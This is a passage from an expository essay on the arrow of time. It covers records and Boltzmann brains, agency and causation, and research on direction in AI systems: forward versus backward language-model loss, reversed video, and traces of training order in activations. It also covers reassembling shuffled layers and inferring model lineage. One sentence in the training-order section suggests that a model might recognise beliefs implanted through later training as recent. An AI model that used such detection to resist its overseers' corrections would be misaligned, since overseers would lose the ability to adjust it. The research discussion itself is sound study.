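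To test this, they simulated simple creatures that dodge rocks on a grid. The rocks break up when time runs forwards and join together when it runs backwards. For half the populations to survive, the creatures needed a 3.7% chance of reproducing at each step in the forward world and a 3.9% chance in the backward one. This is weak evidence for the theory. The simulation ignored the resources needed to store information, and its creatures lived entirely forwards or entirely backwards, so it mainly shows that a world of merging rocks is slightly more dangerous.

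### Why a false record is more probable

An agent can use its memories only if they are true, and judging by statistics alone, they are probably false. Suppose the box of 100 particles has been at equilibrium for a very long time and also contains a 20-bit note, which is equally likely to show any of about a million messages. There are now 60 particles on the left, and the note reads "all 100 were on the left 80 steps ago". This combination occurs by chance about once in 100 million steps, but all 100 particles are on the left only about once in 10³⁰ steps. The note is therefore at least 10²² times more likely to have arisen by chance than to be true.

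*The Thermodynamic Arrow* makes the same point about history, using Boltzmann's suggestion that the order we see is a fluctuation from equilibrium. If that is right, the sixteenth century would be a much rarer fluctuation than the present, because it had lower entropy. Worlds like ours that formed by chance, complete with Shakespeare's plays, would then vastly outnumber worlds in which Shakespeare wrote them. The extreme case is a Boltzmann brain, which forms by fluctuation with a full set of memories of events that never happened. *A Note on Boltzmann Brains* (2015) argues that, under fairly general assumptions, explaining the arrow of time is equivalent to explaining why we are not Boltzmann brains.

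The usual reply is to assume the Past Hypothesis. If the box started with all the particles on the left and a blank note, a note that reports this is probably true. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (Chen, 2020) describes the view that this hypothesis partly justifies our ordinary beliefs about the past. The obvious objection is that this is circular, because our evidence for the hypothesis itself consists of records.

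Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find a worse problem in the argument for Boltzmann brains. The argument relies on the laws of mechanics, which we know only from records of experiments. The present state of the world is compatible with any dynamical law, so someone who rejects all records has no reason to accept the argument's premises. Rovelli and Wolpert accept that their own view is circular too, since we trust records because of the second law and trust the second law because of records. They think this is harmless as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes successful predictions.

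### Choosing what to hold fixed

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) are more cautious in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*. An argument that undermines itself can still have a true conclusion. Let A mean that our records are reliable and B that we are a fluctuation. Suppose B has a probability of 99% given A, and A has a probability of 1% given B. Then B must be 99 times as probable as A, so A cannot have a probability much above 1%. Nobody can consistently accept both conditional probabilities and trust the records, but this does not show which of the three beliefs is wrong.

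Wolpert and colleagues treat the entropy of the universe as a random process whose rules are the same at all times and in both directions, like the count in the box at equilibrium. Such a process predicts nothing about a particular history until someone decides which values to hold fixed, and the answer depends on that choice:

| Entropy held fixed at a low value | What follows |
|---|---|
| Only now | Entropy was higher in the past, and our memories are probably false |
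| Only at the Big Bang | Entropy has risen ever since, as the second law requires |
| Only in the year 1000 | Records of the last thousand years are reliable, but entropy was higher before that |

The third hypothesis, invented to make a point, is as strange as the first. But it allows all of modern science to have happened, so it does not undermine the experiments that support it. Formally, the three hypotheses differ only in the date.

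Wolpert and colleagues argue that a consistent reasoner should hold fixed every value it has good reason to believe, which means the entropy both now and at the Big Bang. For a time t between two fixed times, 0 and f, the probability is then

P(xₜ | x₀, x_f) = P(x₀ | xₜ) P(xₜ | x_f) / P(x₀ | x_f)

Suppose all 100 particles were on the left 80 steps ago, and 76 are there now instead of the expected 60. By this formula, the count one step ago was 75 with probability 0.62 and 77 with probability 0.38, so entropy probably fell in the last step, even though it has risen a great deal since the start.

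They conclude that the Past Hypothesis has the same flaw as the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, because each leaves out one of the two values. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because defenders of the Past Hypothesis normally do take the present macrostate into account when they reason about the past, and entropy still rises as usual with a typical present count of 60. The more serious difficulty is that we know the entropy of the early universe only through a long chain of records. Wolpert and colleagues hold that physics cannot settle whether to trust that chain, so the decision depends on prior probabilities.

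Chen argues that even the Past Hypothesis is not enough. If the universe lasts long enough and allows fluctuations, copies of every observer will eventually appear by chance. Someone who accepts the Past Hypothesis therefore has to add that we are probably between the Big Bang and the first equilibrium. But someone who thinks we live in a fluctuation can similarly add that it is large enough for many of our beliefs to be true. Our present evidence could not distinguish the two theories. Chen assumes that the universe allows many fluctuations, which is still an open question.

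### Whether causes depend on the agent

An agent also needs to know what it can change. We normally say that we can affect the future but not the past because causes come before their effects. Price (2005) argues instead that the direction of causation reflects the viewpoint of an agent who deliberates.

*Ψ-Epistemic Quantum Cosmology?* (2016) summarises Price's argument. Deliberating about an outcome is useless if the agent already knows it. The entropy gradient gives us records of the past but not of the future, so we deliberate about the future rather than the past, which we can already know. On this view, causes come before effects because of how that gradient shapes agents like us. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021) finds a similar idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and quotes Pearl's remark that choosing which variables are inputs and which are outputs creates the asymmetry behind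 talk of interventions. *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* adds that agents cannot choose or change their orientation in time, which would explain why the asymmetry seems objective.

Critics accept much of this but reject the conclusion. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* argues that if there is an entropy gradient and causes are defined in terms of interventions, the asymmetry is perfectly objective. DeWitt allows that human concerns help us identify causes, but holds that the causal relation itself does not depend on any agent's perspective. Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, ties causation to evidence. On this account, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry if deciding to take it for that purpose is good enough reason to believe that they will.

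Ebtekar and Hutter reverse Price's explanation by using causal structure to explain why agents deliberate towards the future. In their models, a local rule determines the chances of forward steps but not of backward ones, so evolution would favour agents that compare the future results of their possible actions. Such agents would also come to regard the past as fixed, because they could make a record false only by tampering with it.

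In *The practical arrow*, a commentary on an account by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Price argues that physics alone is not enough to explain why we cannot affect the past, and that the explanation must also include our own orientation as agents. Price also thinks that accounts based on interventions cannot recover the usual direction of causation without reference to this orientation.

The undated table of colds, hay fever, sneezing and nose-wiping helps separate the two claims. An agent that lived backwards would find the same collider in the table, because the independences don't depend on who reads them. It would draw the same arrows as we do but conclude that they run from later events to earlier ones. The pattern is therefore objective, but Price can still deny that the backward agent would call colds a cause of sneezing, since it would already remember the sneezing by the time of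 the cold and could not deliberate about whether to bring it about. The remaining disagreement is about whether "cause" refers to the pattern or to how agents use it, which data cannot settle.

### Learning which actions cannot be undone

An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment has reason to care about irreversibility, because some actions do permanent damage. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes how artificial agents can learn which ones. A neural network assigns a number to every state of the environment, and training makes this number tend to rise along the agent's trajectories.

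Suppose a robot wanders at random around a room that contains a vase. It moves from left to right as often as from right to left, so giving one side a higher number gains nothing on average. The vase can break but cannot mend, so training gives states with a broken vase a higher number. A sharp rise in this number after an action suggests that the action may be impossible to undo. The paper connects this with safe exploration, where agents must avoid irreversible states, and with detecting harmful side effects.

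The network is trained on recordings that are already in temporal order, so the method does not recover that order. If someone reversed every recording, the network would learn that broken vases come before intact ones. Once trained, it could sort undated snapshots of similar rooms, but only by using the order in its training data.

To learn that breaking a vase is hard to undo, the network also needs many recordings that begin with the vase intact. If a caretaker replaces broken vases and the robot runs for a very long time, breakages and replacements become equally frequent, so the average rise is zero whatever numbers the network assigns.

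## Time and causal order in trained AI systems

The network that learned about broken vases received its recordings in temporal order, and most language models receive their text in temporal order too. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and training raises the probability it assigns to the real text. Training the same kind of model on reversed text shows whether direction matters.

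### Predicting text in both directions

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they predicted the next token or the previous one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. For models with 405 million parameters, the loss on English text was 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, which is 0.76% higher. On French text, the losses were 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards, which is 2.65% higher.

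These gaps are small, but at this size the forward model had the lower loss in all 11 languages tested, including Arabic and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. Four training runs on Greek with different starting weights gave an average gap of 0.069 nats, while the losses varied by only about 0.005. Building the tokens from reversed text did not change the result. The gap grew with the size of the model and the amount of text it could process at once. But the smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, did 0.33% better backwards, so the sign of the gap is reliable only for larger models.

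The gap is surprising because, by the chain rule of probability, a sequence has the same probability whether it is calculated forwards or backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the 81 multiplications of two single digits, such as 3 × 4 = 12. In the forward direction, each factor has nine equally likely values and the two factors determine the answer, so the probability is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81. In the backward direction, 12 of the 81 multiplications have an answer ending in 2, four of those have the answer 12, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the probability is 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4, which is also 1/81.

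The loss equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Since the entropy is the same in both directions, the backward model's higher loss must come from a larger divergence, which means it has learned the same distribution less well.

Multiplying large primes shows how this can happen. The researchers trained models on 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000, with the smaller one first, followed by their product. The product contains the same information as the pair, but finding it from the primes is much easier than finding the primes from it. The losses, in nats, were:

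| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Best possible, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward model learned to divide, since it could find the smaller prime when given the product and the larger prime. But it learned almost nothing about factoring, and this failure accounts for 8.41 of its 12.4 excess nats. An ordinary computer can factor a ten-digit number almost instantly, so the result reflects what this kind of network can learn and compute, not what is hard for every machine.

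The researchers propose that natural language favours the forward direction because people can easily learn a new way of speaking only if it makes a simple change to what they already predict. Simple rules often have complicated inverses. For example, suppose a message has 20 bits and each bit of the reply is the xor of two neighbouring message bits, except the first, which is copied. Each reply bit depends on at most two message bits, but recovering the last message bit requires all 20 reply bits. Since speakers and listeners predict forwards, languages might evolve to keep the forward rules simple.

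In a test with artificial languages of this kind, models first learned a rule and then a slightly altered version of it. After brief further training, the loss for the largest alteration was 0.367 forwards and 0.387 backwards, each with a spread of about 0.014. This result supports the claim about learning but not the claim about how languages evolved. The proposal resembles Pearl and Verma's speculation that people settled on variables that make the future easier to predict.

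The result suggests a way to orient text of unknown direction: train a large model in each direction and choose the one with the lower loss. But this rule finds the direction that is easier to learn, so it would probably have chosen wrongly in the primes example if each product had been written before its factors.

### Whether the training objective is blind to direction

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that the usual training objective assigns the same loss to a body of text and its reversal. This agrees with Papadopoulos and colleagues about ideal models, because the entropy per token, which is the lowest average loss any model can achieve, is the same in both directions.

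Sahasrabudhe predicts that matched forward and backward training runs will have indistinguishable learning curves, but the experiments found a persistent gap. The results differ because Sahasrabudhe's proof reverses both the text and the mask that controls which tokens the network can use. The network then still predicts each original token from the ones that originally came before it, so only the storage order has changed. The proof does not apply to a real backward model, which keeps the mask and has to learn different conditional probabilities.

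Sahasrabudhe also points out that text can have the same entropy in both directions and still be irreversible. The three-position wheel, for example, has an entropy of 0.47 bits per tick in either direction, though its forward and reversed statistics differ greatly. Sahasrabudhe concludes that training misses this asymmetry. But a model that learned the wheel's statistics would give clockwise moves a probability of 0.9, so it would assign a much lower probability to a reversed recording than to the original. Although the objective doesn't favour either direction of training, a model trained in one direction can still distinguish normal text from reversed text.

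A later experiment partly replicates the gap. Luo, Ramscar and Love (*Beyond Human-Like Processing*, 2024) trained models of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, either as written or with every character in reverse order. The backward models had a higher loss at all three sizes. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison because each direction had its own set of tokens, so the losses per token are not strictly comparable.

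The backward models' consistently higher loss did not make them worse at a practical task, telling real abstracts from altered ones. Each of the 200 test pairs contained a real abstract and a version with altered results. The backward models chose the real abstract slightly more often than the forward models, but the difference was not significant. The largest forward and backward models both outperformed human experts.

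### Reversed video

A model that receives a video without being told its direction faces the film-strip problem directly. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, tested this with 212 three-second clips of events such as falls, explosions and people cutting things. Each clip appeared once forwards and once backwards:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little reasoning | 61.1% |
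| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.5% |

The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only clips on which people largely agreed and excluded back-and-forth motion. On the original set of 360 clips, people misjudged 39% of the reversed versions and 9% of the forward ones. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "forward", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of clips.

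Neither more frames nor more reasoning helped much. GPT-4.1 scored 60.6% when it received every frame, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 58.7% with the most reasoning. Training two smaller models on up to 5,000 labelled clips left them close to chance. This training did not change the image encoder, so it could not restore any motion information the encoder had discarded.

Video encoders, which turn clips into lists of numbers that other systems can use, differ greatly in how much their output depends on playback direction. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares each encoder's outputs for a clip and its reversal, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two outputs point the same way. On one dataset, the score was 0.37 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own internal descriptions of missing parts of a video, and 0.85 for VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching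 videos with text. A low score shows that order affects the output, but not that the encoder can tell which direction is the true one. V-JEPA 2 also did better on a more relevant measure, based on pairs of opposite verbs such as "open" and "close", scoring 0.77 to VideoPrism's 0.43.

Models can perform well on ordinary video questions without using the direction of time, because the objects in view, such as a hand on a door handle, often suggest the answer. In a test described in *ArrowGEV* (2026), a small Qwen model had to find when an event such as opening a door happened. It still found the event when the video was reversed and the door was closing. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for interpreting a video and its reversal differently. Accuracy rose by as much as 20% on their test of direction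 and 10% on standard video questions, so at least part of the weakness came from training.

Matta and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show what the models of late 2026 can do. Models also learn the direction of everyday events from videos that mostly run forwards, so a high score would show that a model had learned which events are normal, not that it had found the direction without prior information.

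### Traces of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, reveal when it learned something. They trained a language model with about a billion parameters in six stages, each with facts about different people. They replaced the people's real names with invented ones, such as "prickly cyan mouse", so that earlier training could not reveal the order.

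After the last stage, the researchers asked new questions about the invented names and averaged the activations for each stage. The six averages lay in training order along one direction in activation space. The researchers computed this direction from the known first and last stages of two training runs, and it also ordered the stages correctly in two other runs with different names. A linear classifier could distinguish names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train it. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish.

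A stage's position along this line depends on more than its date. Repeating an old stage at the end moved its average to the most recent position and sometimes reversed the order of other stages. Training on one stage three times as long also made it look more recent, so an analyst who did not know how long each stage lasted could mistake a long early stage for a late one. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance.

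Interpreting this trace, like interpreting a footprint, requires some knowledge of the starting state. In the experiment, names the model had never seen lay at one end of the line and those it had seen most recently lay at the other. A direction computed from unseen names and names from the first stage also put all six stages in order. An analyst could in principle invent new names to find the "never seen" end, then order the other names without knowing any dates.

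The researchers could not explain the trace by the size of the activations or by the model's confidence. They also trained a model to report which of two stages a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of names it had not been trained to classify. A model might therefore be able to recognise beliefs implanted through further training as recent. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use the information, but it does not show that models normally do so.

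### Putting shuffled layers back in order

The order of computation inside a network is a causal order, since each layer changes the input to the next. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) solved a puzzle that required reassembling a network of 48 blocks from its shuffled pieces. Each block multiplies its input by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original input. Park first had to find which matrices belonged together and then put the blocks in order, with about 10¹²² possible arrangements in all.

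The weights alone were enough to pair the matrices. Training tends to keep signals at roughly the same size through a block. If a block multiplies a signal by 1 + r, where r varies between inputs, the average squared size stays constant only if 2r + r² averages zero, so r must be negative on average. Both matrices contribute to r, so this pattern appears only when they were trained together. Park's score for the pattern was at least 1.76 for every correct pair and at most 0.58 for every wrong one.

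Ordering the blocks was harder because each makes only a small change to the signal, so swapping two of them makes little difference to the output. Park first got a rough order from the weights alone by sorting the blocks by the size of their second matrix, assuming that later blocks make larger changes. Park then ran the network on 10,000 recorded inputs and compared its outputs with the original predictions, swapping neighbouring blocks whenever that reduced the error. After 72 swaps, the error was zero. Each swap can correct at most one pair of blocks, so the rough order already had at least 1,056 of the 1,128 pairs right.

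This is a good result for a single network, but it does not establish that later blocks always have larger weights. The exact solution also depended on having every block's mechanism, which let Park calculate what each arrangement would do. An analyst with a table of sleep and mood data has to infer both the mechanisms and their order.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) measures how much layer order matters in networks that make predictions from tables. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy was 80.6% with the original order, 68.2% with the layers reversed and 65.0% with them shuffled. Accuracy therefore depends on layer order, even if some neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable.

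### Causal discovery inside a network

An analyst could record the activations of many units over many inputs and apply causal discovery to the resulting table. The standard assumptions fit this setting badly because, in most networks, the input and weights determine every activation.

Faithfulness fails when some variables exactly determine others, as it did when the inductive causation algorithm was run on four variables: two bits, their xor, and the pair of bits treated as one variable. Units in real networks usually combine many inputs, so one unit rarely determines another by itself. But the values of an entire layer can determine everything the network computes after it, and conditioning on enough of those values causes the same problem.

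If the analyst records only a few units, the effects of the others look like noise. This noise is generally not independent of the recorded units, because all the units respond to the same input. For example, the output of each of Park's blocks is its input plus another term. This looks like an additive noise model, but the block computes the added term from the input, so a residual test would have no reason to find the right direction.

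Training also undermines the assumption that mechanisms are independent of each other and of their inputs. It adjusts each layer to the signals it receives and to what later layers do with its output, like the sensor whose engineer matched its response to common inputs. Park's pairing method can identify two matrices that belong together because they share information that independently designed ones would not. Violations of independence can therefore help to reconstruct a network, but they make independence an unsafe test of direction.

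Someone with access to the network has little need for such tests. The program specifies which units feed into which others. The analyst can also change one activation, rerun the same input and compare the results. Because the analyst changes nothing else, the comparison can even show what would have happened otherwise, which is the third kind of question in Bareinboim and colleagues' hierarchy.

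Interventions don't remove the problem of choosing variables. The average activity of units in layers 3 and 9, for example, both affects layer 6 and responds to it, like the two doses of aspirin merged into one variable.

### Closed models and past training runs

Observational methods remain useful when an analyst cannot inspect a model's weights or rerun its training. Companies often provide access to a model without its weights, and retraining a large model can be far too expensive. An analyst can still experiment on a closed model's behaviour by choosing prompts, but cannot experiment on its training this way.

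*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses randomness that is already part of training. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models tend to remember later examples better. Suppose Alice knows the order in which her model saw its data and suspects that Bob's model derives from hers. She measures the probability Bob's model assigns to each example and tests whether it tends to be higher for examples her model saw later.

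Because the shuffle was random, Bob's model cannot have influenced it, and an unrelated model would match it only by chance. A correlation therefore shows that Alice's training run influenced Bob's model. The main exception is a model whose developer reused the same order. The researchers tested over 40 models derived from two families of open models, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. When only text from Bob's model was available, one version of the test needed a few hundred tokens but required Alice to repeat the last part of her training with new shuffles. Another version required no retraining but needed several hundred thousand tokens.

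Other methods try to reconstruct a family tree of models. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, start with the distance between two models' weights, which is smallest for a model and its direct descendants. Distance is symmetric, so it can show which models lie between others but not which came first. To find the direction, they measure how many extreme values the weights contain. This number rises during broad initial training and falls during later specialised training, so an analyst who mistook one kind of training for the other would get the order backwards.

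*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that each model assigns to examples from known training tasks, not the models' weights. Suppose a base model learns law, and the resulting model then learns medicine. The first descendant does better than the base model on law, and the second does better on both subjects. These nested sets of skills put the models in order, much as nested histories order variables in a factored set. A model that learned only law and another that learned only medicine would have no order relative to each other.

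Across 25 family trees, the method found the correct parent for 74% of models when it used the original training examples, compared with about 17% for random guesses in trees of seven models. However, the analyst had to know the base model and all the training tasks, and had to have every intermediate model in the collection. If the law model were missing, the analyst could not tell from the nested sets which subject the final model had learned first.

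Some methods find temporal structure in weights without recovering an order. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained separate models on successive periods of online posts and reviews, then used the models' weights to find when the data had changed. The analysis received the periods in chronological order and its hidden states could only move forward, so it located boundaries within a known timeline.

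Logs of interacting AI agents usually have timestamps, so the harder question is which agent influenced which. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of influence if the agents are copies of one model, because they may reach the same plan without contact. Matching random choices are better evidence, because agents are unlikely to make the same ones independently unless they share a source of random numbers.

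Without timestamps, a match would suggest contact but not its direction. Even if one agent's report contained all of the other's random choices and several more, either report could have come first, as in the example of the ten envelopes.
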